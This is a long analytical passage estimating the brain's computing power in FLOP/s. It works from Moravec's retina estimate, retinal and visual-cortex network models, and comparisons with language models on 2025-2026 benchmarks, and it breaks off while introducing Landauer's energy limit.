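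Moravec's estimate of 1e14 replaced an earlier one of 1e13. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he got 1e13 for his 1988 book by scaling up by the number of neurons. *The Universal Robot* (1991) gives the same total. He later scaled by volume instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. But his 1998 paper gives the brain 1e11 neurons and the retina 1e8, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the total by neuron count 1e12. To get 1e13, he needed a ratio of 10,000, which is midway in powers of ten between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000. He may have chosen it as a compromise, since the 1988 book already mentioned that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

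Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions for each, so its performance was equivalent to about 3e12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of the 1e14 he estimated for the whole brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because nothing else supports that fraction. It would be about a third if the brain's total were 1e13 and about one in 3,000 if the total were 1e16, and neither fraction is obviously wrong.

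Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions per second works out to only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. He accepted that this probably wasn't enough to simulate a neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

A more serious objection is that Moravec's calculation omits several things the retina does besides detecting edges and motion. Ganglion cell activity keeps up with a moving object's true position, even though the rods and cones respond with a delay. Some cells respond when a regular series of flashes skips one. The retina also adjusts its sensitivity as the light varies by a factor of about a billion over a day, and it suppresses its signals while the eyes jump from one point to another.

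However, these functions may not take much more computation. Meister said that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and that the main circuit would need far more computation. Some of the other functions may need almost no extra computation. According to *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a 2024 study of mice, researchers who analyzed a network model of the retina found that its response to a missing flash arises from simpler computations in the circuit.

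### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict how individual ganglion cells respond to natural scenes, which is harder than predicting their responses to spots and bars. Carlsmith bases estimates on two of these networks.

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues described the first in a 2019 preprint that a journal later published. They recorded from salamander retinas and trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict each cell's firing rate in 10-millisecond steps. The correlation between its predictions and the real responses was above 0.7. The retina's own responses to repeated showings of the same scene have a correlation of about 0.8 with each other.

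Eleanor Batty and colleagues published the second in 2017, using primate retinas and a natural film. Their recurrent network captured about 80% of the variation in the cells' responses that a model could in principle explain.

Stephen Baccus, a co-author of the salamander study, went through the network's computation layer by layer in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The input is an image of 50 × 50 pixels. The first layer has 8 × 36 × 36 units, and at every step each unit processes a patch of 15 × 15 pixels from each of the last 40 frames. Each pixel takes one multiplication and one addition, so each unit uses 18,000 FLOPs and the layer uses 1.87e8. The second layer adds 1.05e7. The last step, which combines the second layer's outputs into a prediction for one ganglion cell, adds 10,816. The total is 1.97e8 FLOPs every 10 milliseconds,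 or about 2e10 FLOP/s.

Predicting the responses of more cells adds little computation, because all the cells can share the network's first two layers. The computation per cell therefore depends almost entirely on how many cells share a network.

| Cells sharing the network | FLOP/s for the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e6 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97e10 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 | 1.97e10 | 2e9 | 2e15 |
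| 676 | 2.04e10 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 2.24e10 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells. Baccus could easily imagine a network serving 676 or 2,500 cells, which match the sizes of the network's second layer and input image. Carlsmith uses 2,500, which gives about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and 1e13 for the retina, but he says he doesn't know how to pick the right number. The choice matters because the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 2,000.

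One way to choose is by how much of the image each network has to cover. Sharing a 2,500-pixel network among 2,500 cells assumes one pixel per ganglion cell, but the human retina has about five cones per ganglion cell. If each pixel stood for one cone, covering 5 million cones would take 2,000 copies of the network, each shared by 500 ganglion cells. That comes to 4e13 FLOP/s, so 1e13 may be a few times too low for a network of this design.

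The recurrent network takes less computation. Its first layer has 50 units, each of which receives 31 × 31 pixels and the layer's own 50 previous outputs. The second layer also has 50 units, with 100 inputs each. Together they need about 1.1e5 FLOPs per step, or about 1.3e8 FLOP/s at 1,200 steps per second. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e8 and counts the whole network for each cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. That estimate is probably too high, because Batty's network was also designed to be shared among cells. If each network predicted only one cell, the recurrent one would need about 150 times less computation than the convolutional one, even though its time steps are much shorter.

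Memory explains part of the saving. The convolutional network reprocesses the last 400 milliseconds of images at every step, while the recurrent one processes each frame once and stores the information needed later. Spieler and colleagues made a similar saving when they used memory units to imitate a pyramidal neuron. Recurrence may also improve accuracy. Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, found that recurrent connections play a key role in modelling how the retina encodes complex moving scenes.

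Neither network fully replaces a retina. Both take small black-and-white images, and Baccus's laboratory had hardly tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dark. Most researchers also think that correlations between cells carry information, so a model that predicts each cell's response well could still get the combined signal wrong. Human retinas have about 20 types of ganglion cell, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky January 23 2020* (2020). Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded some 50 billion spikes from around 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough data. Filling these gaps could take larger networks, but Baccus expected a fairly small one to be enough, with about one simple unit per retinal cell or somewhat fewer.

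### Why predicting spikes takes more computation than finding edges

Moravec allows 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, while the convolutional network uses about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and the recurrent network about 1e8. Differences in update rate explain factors of 10 and 120 of these gaps, since Moravec's detectors update 10 times a second, the convolutional network 100 times and the recurrent network 1,200 times. The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from the work done per update, which is 100 instructions per cell for Moravec, roughly 90,000 FLOPs for the convolutional network and 110,000 for the recurrent one.

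The networks' task is also harder. A network that predicts spikes has to reproduce each cell's particular response, including details that may make no difference to what the animal sees, whereas a robot's edge detector only has to find edges well enough for the robot to use them.

Some features of the retina's signals may exist only because the optic nerve is narrow. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained artificial networks to classify objects in photographs. When they severely limited the number of units in the early layers, as the optic nerve limits the number of fibres, those units developed receptive fields with a centre and a surround, like those of ganglion cells. When the early layers had plenty of units, the units responded to lines at particular angles instead. A machine that recognises objects without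 an optic nerve may therefore not need to copy the retina's signals, though an implant that feeds signals to a living brain still would.

The networks probably also use more computation than their task requires. Nobody designed them to be as small as possible, and image classifiers process larger images, in colour, using a similar 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if edge and motion detection took only 1e9 instructions per second while the retina's other functions raised the total by a factor of 10,000 or more. Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

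Baccus's sketch of one simple unit per cell suggests a figure in between. Sarpeshkar put the number of synapses in the retina at about 1e9. A program that did one multiplication and one addition per synapse 100 times a second would need 2e11 FLOP/s, 50 to 500 times less than the estimates from the two networks. Sarpeshkar's own estimate was at least 1e10, based on one multiplication per synapse about 12 times a second. Both figures assume that one number can describe each synapse, and they leave out the time course of its effects. Even so, a figure between 1e10 and 1e12 seems more likely for everything the retina does than either 1e9 or 1e14.

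### Choosing a scaling factor

Carlsmith scales the retina estimates up to the whole brain by five different measures.

| Measure | Retina | Brain | Ratio | From 1e9 | From 1e13 | From 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.02 to 0.4 g | 1,500 g | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Volume | 0.015 to 0.4 cm³ | 1,400 to 1,500 cm³ | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
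| Neurons | 1e7 to 1e8 | 1e11 | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e9 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 0.0034 W | 14.6 W | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The estimates range from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s. The choice of retina model accounts for a factor of 1e5 of that range, and the choice of measure accounts for a factor of up to 1e3.

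The wide ranges for mass and volume come from a disagreement about the size of the retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square, while Sarpeshkar gave its area as 2,500 square millimetres, at least 25 times as much. Both must be wrong, because a human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across and so has a surface of only about 1,800 square millimetres, of which the retina lines roughly two-thirds, or 1,200. At Sarpeshkar's thickness of 0.16 millimetres, the retina's volume would be 0.19 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be about 7,000 times as large. Moravec's 1e9 would then scale to 7e12, much closer to his 1988 figure than to the better-known 1e14. His later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* also makes the retina too small, since its figure of 5e10 instructions per second for each gram of nerve tissue follows from a retina weighing only 0.02 grams.

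The energy-use ratio adds little independent support for a figure near 4,000, because Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use partly from his estimate of its weight.

The choice of measure was already in dispute in 1998, when the journal that published Moravec's article printed responses to it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that volumes aren't comparable because retinal and brain tissue are structured differently. He preferred to count neurons. With 1e8 in the retina and 1e11 to 1e12 in the brain, the ratio is 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's total might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio gives a total of 1e12 to 1e13, which would make Moravec's 1e14 too large.

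Sandberg also made his own estimate, based on columns of about 100 neurons in the cortex. He multiplied 1e14 links between columns by 100 spikes per second and got 1e16 operations per second. Like Bostrom's estimate of the same year, this depends on a very high firing rate. At one spike per second, the estimate would be 1e14 operations per second.

Moravec replied that evolution could produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, using the same materials and energy. He therefore expected brains to get as much useful computation as possible from each unit of volume, however many neurons that took. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

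He seems right that neuron counts are a poor measure, since they give each of the cerebellum's many tiny cells the same weight as a large pyramidal neuron. But volume has a similar weakness. If Sarpeshkar's synapse count and the corrected retinal volume are about right, the brain has 14 to 140 times as many synapses per cubic centimetre as the retina. Volume would be a fair measure only if those extra synapses did little extra computation.

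Scaling by synapse count makes more sense if synapses do most of the brain's computing, as most mechanistic estimates assume. Moravec's estimate of 1e9 instructions per second for 1e9 retinal synapses works out to one instruction per synapse per second. The simplest mechanistic estimate, with one FLOP per spike and one spike per second, gives the same figure. One number comes from robot vision and the other from counting spikes, so their agreement is some evidence for both. But the agreement depends on the retinal synapse count, and Carlsmith could not tell where that count came from. Divided by the same count, the compute of the two networks is 10,000 to 100,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, far more than the 100 FLOPs per spike at the top of Carlsmith's range.

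### How the rest of the brain differs

Any of these ratios can mislead if the retina isn't typical of the brain. Sandberg thought the retina might do less computing for its size than the cortex, because it has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network with shorter distances between cells. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of programs that did its job. He thought his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into most of the brain. But the estimate could also be too low, since brain tissue that doesn't have to be transparent may be able to use better designs.

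One difference is that the retina probably changes much less with experience than the rest of the brain does, so a model of it leaves out most of the computation that learning requires. Including that computation could double the total or increase it further, depending on the learning rule.

Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina travel mostly in one direction, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to each other. This feedback could make spike timing matter to within a millisecond, and a model that averages firing over 10 milliseconds would miss that timing. Using one-millisecond steps would require ten times as many updates. Baccus expected that a model could capture the timing without simulating the neurons' biophysics.

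Even so, the retina is a complex circuit. Meister pointed out that it probably has about a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. Baccus was less sure, answering "maybe" when asked whether neurons in the cortex would take about as much computation to model as those in the retina, though he thought a comparison by volume might work.

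Estimates from the two networks range from 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers them weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17, mainly because he doesn't know how the networks would scale to a whole retina and because they may use far more computation than the retina's function requires. He also accepts that the estimates could be too low, because accurate predictions in all conditions might take larger networks or the rest of the brain might do more computing for its size than the retina does.

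## Scaling up from the visual cortex, and comparing with AI systems that do human tasks

The visual cortex, at the back of the head, continues the analysis of images that the retina begins. It is more typical of the brain than the retina is, but researchers know much less about what it does. Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, using an image classifier, a program that names the main object in a photograph. Image classifiers do at least a little of the visual cortex's work. Newer AI systems do whole human tasks, such as writing software, so their FLOP/s can be compared with estimates for the brain without matching them to any one region.

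### From one classifier to a whole brain

The classifier is a neural network called EfficientNet-B2, which ranks 1,000 categories for a given photograph. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its top five include the right category about 95% of the time. A person who took a similar test scored 94.9%. Classifying one image takes 1e9 FLOPs. People can recognise about ten images per second, so classifying at human speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s.

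Carlsmith scales this up with three assumed quantities:

FLOP/s for the brain = 1e10 × m ÷ (s × v)

Here s is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to classifying images while a person is doing so, and v is the visual cortex's share of the whole brain. The multiplier m is how many times more computation a classifier would need to be truly as good as a person. The middle columns of the table give the brain's FLOP/s before multiplying by m.

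| s | If v is 10% | If v is 1% | m | Range after multiplying by m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1e12 | 1e13 | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| 1% | 1e13 | 1e14 | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| 0.3% | 3e13 | 3e14 | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

Halving either share, s or v, doubles the estimate. Across the values in the table, s changes the estimate by a factor of about 30, v by a factor of 10 and the multiplier m by a factor of 100. Without the multiplier, no combination exceeds 3e14 FLOP/s.

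The visual cortex's share of the brain, v, is the easiest of the three to check. Carlsmith measures it by neurons and guesses that the visual cortex has 1e9 to 1e10, though he suspects the top figure is too high because it is more than half the neurons in the whole cortex. Chimpanzee counts suggest a number within this range. One study found 675 million neurons in V1, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and another found about 1.4 billion. The next area, V2, had about 800 million. If human areas have twice as many neurons as chimpanzee ones, as he assumes for V2, these two areas alone hold 3 to 4.4 billion, or 3% to 5% of the brain's neurons. Using volume or synapses instead would probably make v larger and the estimate lower, because the cortex has a bigger share of the brain's volume and synapses than of its neurons.

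He has little evidence for s. The low figure of 0.3% corresponds to about 1% of V1, which Dario Amodei suggested as a conservative comparison.

A multiplier of 10 roughly allows for image size, since the classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. A multiplier of 100 reflects the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. A multiplier of 1,000 includes a further factor of ten for other improvements, a figure Carlsmith admits he made up.

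Choosing a different visual task would also change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and outlines several objects in one picture, uses 3e11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. With s at 1% and no multiplier, running it ten times per second gives an estimate of 3e15 to 3e16 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith draws only a weak conclusion from this. Getting well above 1e17, the top of his mechanistic range, requires assuming both that the classifier's job occupies about 1% of V1 and that doing it as well as a person takes over a thousand times more computation. Neither assumption seems likely to him, so he doubts that the range is far too low.

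That inference depends on s being a meaningful quantity, and Carlsmith worries that it may not be. Adapting an analogy from Nick Beckstead, he suggests that asking for s may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even "at least a millionth" would be a mistaken reply to the wheelbarrow question, because the question has no meaningful answer.

### How closely these networks resemble visual cortex

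The best reason to think the comparison makes sense is that networks trained to classify images also predict the activity of real neurons. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared such a network with recordings from monkeys. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the predictable variation in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. That was nearly twice as much as the best competing models explained. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, an intermediate area.

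Santiago Cadena and colleagues did the same for monkey V1 in 2019. Features from an image classifier explained 51.6% of the predictable variation in the neurons' firing. A smaller network trained directly on the neural recordings explained 49.8%, so features learned by classifying objects predicted V1 activity at least as well as features learned from V1 itself. Units in the early layers of classifiers also tend to detect edges at particular angles, as V1 neurons do. In another 2019 study, researchers used a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire faster than natural images did.

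Counting only the predictable variation in firing can make a network look more like V1 than it is. Cadena's team recorded 307 neurons, but the image accounted for at least 15% of the variation in firing in only 166 of them. In those 166, it accounted for about 28% on average, and the network could explain half of that. Since only about half of the neurons met the 15% threshold, Carlsmith halves the result again and calculates that the network explained 7% of all the variation in V1.

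If 7% were also the share of V1's capacity that goes to classifying images, and V1 were 0.3% to 3% of the brain, scaling the classifier up to the whole brain would give between 5e12 and 5e13 FLOP/s before any multiplier. But the share of activity a model explains need not match the share of computation it performs. Konrad Kording pointed out to Carlsmith that a trivial fact about a computer can explain half of the variation in its transistors' activity.

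Later research has made neural prediction look less useful for this estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 vision models under controlled conditions and compared them with primate behaviour and with neural responses in several areas of the primate visual cortex. Larger models kept behaving more like primates, but their ability to predict neural responses levelled off. Neural prediction therefore can't show how large m should be, because a network that uses 100 times more computation may predict neural responses no better while doing the visual task much better.

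The network's design also has little effect on how well it matches the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and the variety of training images had the most consistent effect. If such different networks match the brain equally well, a good match is weak evidence that any one of them does the same computation as the brain, or a similar amount of it.

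Overall scores can also hide differences in what a model gets right. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses brain scans of eight people who looked at the same natural images. It splits the brain's response into components that recur when a person sees the same image again, then checks which can be predicted from a model and which from another person's brain. A model could predict responses accurately overall and still miss components that can be predicted well from other people's brains.

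### What a classifier leaves out

The visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to images are also affected by the animal's own movements, and V1 responds differently to the same picture depending on where in a virtual maze the mouse thinks it is. Human V1 fills in missing stages of an interrupted motion. Its neurons also change with experience, whereas a classifier's weights are fixed after training. Kate Storrs, who studies vision with neural networks, told Open Philanthropy that labelling a picture uses very little of what human vision can do, since people also see a three-dimensional space that they can move through.

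The classifier's "human-level" score is also specific to one test. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly tell apart more than 10,000 kinds of object. In 1987 Irving Biederman estimated 30,000, which he considered generous. People also recognise individual things, such as their own mug. In 2019 researchers photographed everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, and the accuracy of existing networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on these photographs. BiT-L recovered much of that loss a year later, which is why Carlsmith uses it for his factor of 100.

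In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people images for only 200 milliseconds and compared their accuracy with that of neural networks. The networks scored more than five percentage points higher on images like those they had learned from, but people generally did better than the networks on distorted images.

The amount of arithmetic a task needs also has no fixed relation to the amount of brain tissue it occupies. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Object recognition is a fairer test than multiplication because natural selection strongly favored animals that were good at spotting food and predators.

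### Speech, translation and hearing

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the same method to other skills, comparing AI systems with the amount of brain activity that a task seems to involve. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, used about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech roughly as well as a person. Drexler assumed that speech recognition occupies more than 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need at most 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system used 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, and he assumed that translation occupies 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s.

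Kurzweil's 2005 book contains two similar estimates. For the first, Lloyd Watts, who built models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 1e11 calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that the regions responsible make up 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e14 for the whole brain. His second estimate, 1e15, scales up from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that took 1e8 calculations per second. This method doesn't require guessing what share of the brain performs a task, but it assumes that neurons elsewhere in the brain take as much computation to simulate as those in the cerebellum.

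These totals run from 1e12 to 1e15, on the low side of the mechanistic range. Drexler's depend especially on what counts as human quality, since the 2019 translation system was much worse than a good human translator. Carlsmith did not check any of the totals, and expects all estimates of this type to share the problems of the image classifier.

### How much computation a language model uses

AI systems now do many tasks that a whole person does, so a newer comparison can use the whole brain instead of individual regions. Most of these systems are language models, which read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, which takes about 2 FLOPs for each parameter it uses. Many models use only some of their parameters, called "active" parameters, for each token.

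The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, with weights that anyone can download. It has the same basic design as the company's V3 model and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOPs per active parameter, each token takes about 7.4e10 FLOPs. At 50 tokens per second, a typical speed for a chatbot and far faster than a person talks, the model uses 3.7e12 FLOP/s.

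For other models, the total number of parameters gives an upper limit. Devstral 2, a coding model by the French company Mistral, has 123 billion parameters, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 148*. The Chinese model Qwen-3.5-397B has 397 billion, as its name indicates.

| Model | Parameters used per token | FLOPs per token | FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second | Compared with 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
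| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 37 billion | 7.4e10 | 3.7e12 | 1/270 |
| Devstral 2 | At most 123 billion | 2.5e11 | 1.2e13 | 1/80 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | At most 397 billion | 7.9e11 | 4e13 | 1/25 |

All three are well below 1e15 FLOP/s. At three tokens per second, close to the speed of speech, DeepSeekMath-V2 would need only 2.2e11.

The rule of 2 FLOPs per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and for very long texts it can exceed the rest of the model's computation. The figures in the table therefore apply to short exchanges. They also count only the computation for generating tokens, although a model given a large set of documents may process many times more tokens than it generates.

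The functional method can also be applied to these figures. If a model that uses 3.7e12 FLOP/s did 0.37% of what a brain does, the estimate for the whole brain would be 1e15 FLOP/s. For an estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s, the model would have to do only 0.0037%. Reading, writing and reasoning surely make up more of human thought than that, which seems to favour the lower estimates. But nobody knows how to measure the fraction, and a language model writes computer code faster than any person while failing at things a child can do.

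### Carlsmith's sample tasks six years later

Asking which tasks a system can do avoids the need for a fraction. If a machine does a task with a certain number of FLOP/s, then that many FLOP/s is enough for the task. Carlsmith's sample tasks included the hour-long software problem and the *Nature* review, both of which he chose before the results for the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020. Another was getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics competition for undergraduates.

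Models have made the most progress in mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Newer models solve much harder problems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, list computer-checked work on the Navier-Stokes equations and the generalised Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent achievements.

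We can compare the DeepSeek result with the brain in FLOPs because the model's size is public. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a contestant's brain would perform 2.2e19 FLOPs in six hours. With the same amount of computation, DeepSeekMath-V2 could process 290 million tokens, or 24 million for each of the 12 problems. A single attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 7.4e15 FLOPs, which the brain would do in about seven seconds at that rate. But DeepSeek got its score by having the model write many proofs, check them and revise the best ones over several rounds. That process may well have used more than 24 million tokens on each of the hardest problems, so the result doesn't by itself show that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to finish the competition on time.

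Programming is close behind. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, which tests models on software problems as agents that run programs and act on the results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* also reports that Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and produced a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop. The best model for mathematics is not necessarily the best for code. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability but 164 on the equivalent index for software, where the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Models can do many programming tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, but a score of about 70% means there are still many they can't do reliably.

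The evidence on whether models can review a *Nature* paper is less direct. Any current model can write a fluent review, but a good review requires deciding which findings matter and whether the evidence supports them, and models are weaker at this. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models had trouble picking out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. Those habits would make a model a poor reviewer, although judging someone else's finished paper may be easier than doing the research.

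Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't work out how many FLOP/s these achievements took. If Fable 5.2 had ten times as many active parameters as DeepSeekMath-V2, one copy generating 50 tokens per second would use 3.7e13 FLOP/s, less than a twentieth of 1e15.

### Long reasoning and many agents

Models now often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents may call a model hundreds of times. For such tasks, the total number of FLOPs is a better measure than the FLOP/s of one copy writing at a steady speed. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s uses 3.6e18 FLOPs in an hour, enough for DeepSeekMath-V2 to process 49 million tokens.

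An AI agent could use more computation than a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s on tasks from BankerToolBench, which tests models on the work of junior investment bankers. People took five hours on average per task, which comes to 1.8e19 FLOPs at that rate. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, an agent may call its model up to 539 times for one task. If Qwen-3.5-397B, one of the models tested, used all its parameters for every token, 1.8e19 FLOPs would cover about 42,000 tokens for each of those calls. An agent that rereads a long set of accounts at every call could use more, unless it stores the results of earlier reading. Qwen probably uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which would raise the limit.

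The operating system is a more extreme case. Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself (subagents) for eight days. If each copy used 3.7e12 FLOP/s, as DeepSeekMath-V2 would at 50 tokens per second, together they would have used 3.7e15 FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, and 2.6e21 FLOPs over the eight days. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would take about 710 hours, or 18 working weeks, to do the same amount of computation. One engineer would probably need longer than that to write an operating system, so even this project may have taken no more computation than a person would have used. The real total could easily be ten times higher or lower, since the size of Fable 5.2 is unknown and the copies must have read a lot of code as well as writing it.

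Costs vary widely even between models doing the same job. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that each task on AA-Briefcase, a test based on office projects lasting several weeks, costs about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Prices include profit and other expenses, so the difference in FLOPs may be much smaller. Claude Fable 5 got the best results but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

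### Where models still do worse than people

Vision is one of the weakest areas of current models, even though image classifiers seemed to have matched human vision. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On average, they answered four versions of a question correctly, four times each, for 85.8% of the questions. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. The researchers built the set from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, but not how much worse they are at seeing than at handling text.

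Other tests have found the same difficulty. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models and attributed 53% to misperceiving the picture, 41% to failing to infer what the picture didn't show, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses pictures that a person has to look over repeatedly, for example to count separate regions or follow a path. GPT-5.5, the best of six models in July 2026, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%.

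Newer models beat people at some visual judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test about the positions of objects in a scene, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which things were closer or further left, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so these differences are approximate.

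Closing the remaining gap may not take more FLOP/s. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer, which uses more computation, helped far less with visual questions than with text. The models evidently need something other than longer reasoning. They may need different training, which wouldn't necessarily take more FLOP/s, or they may need to process the image itself in more detail, which could.

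Models also do worse at ordinary professional work than their mathematics scores would lead one to expect. None of the six models that Hong tested reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a top score of 65% a month earlier, so the best models seem to be improving quickly. On GDPx, a test of expert work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, the best score in November 2026 was 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

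Carlsmith's question was about all the tasks a brain can do. If a model solves Putnam problems with 1e13 FLOP/s, that is enough compute for Putnam problems, but the hardest human tasks might need far more. Failures are just as hard to convert into a compute estimate, because a model can lack the right software even when its hardware is fast enough. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI does paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% by mid-2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models also had better scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Better scaffolding can make a model more capable without adding parameters, though often by having it run for longer.

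## Setting an upper bound from the brain's energy use

The energy-limit method relies on fewer guesses about what neurons do than the mechanistic and functional methods. It divides the brain's power use, about 20 watts, by the least energy that a step of computation can use, which gives a rate that the brain can't exceed.

Some physical limits are far too loose to help. Carlsmith mentions the physicist Seth Lloyd's 2000 calculation that a computer of one kilogram and one litre could perform at most 5e50 operations per second, though its memory would resemble a nuclear explosion. A much lower limit follows from a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961.

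### Why erasing information takes energy

Suppose a program adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81. It has erased information, because nobody can tell from the answer whether the inputs were 58 and 23 or another pair, such as 80 and 1. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693.

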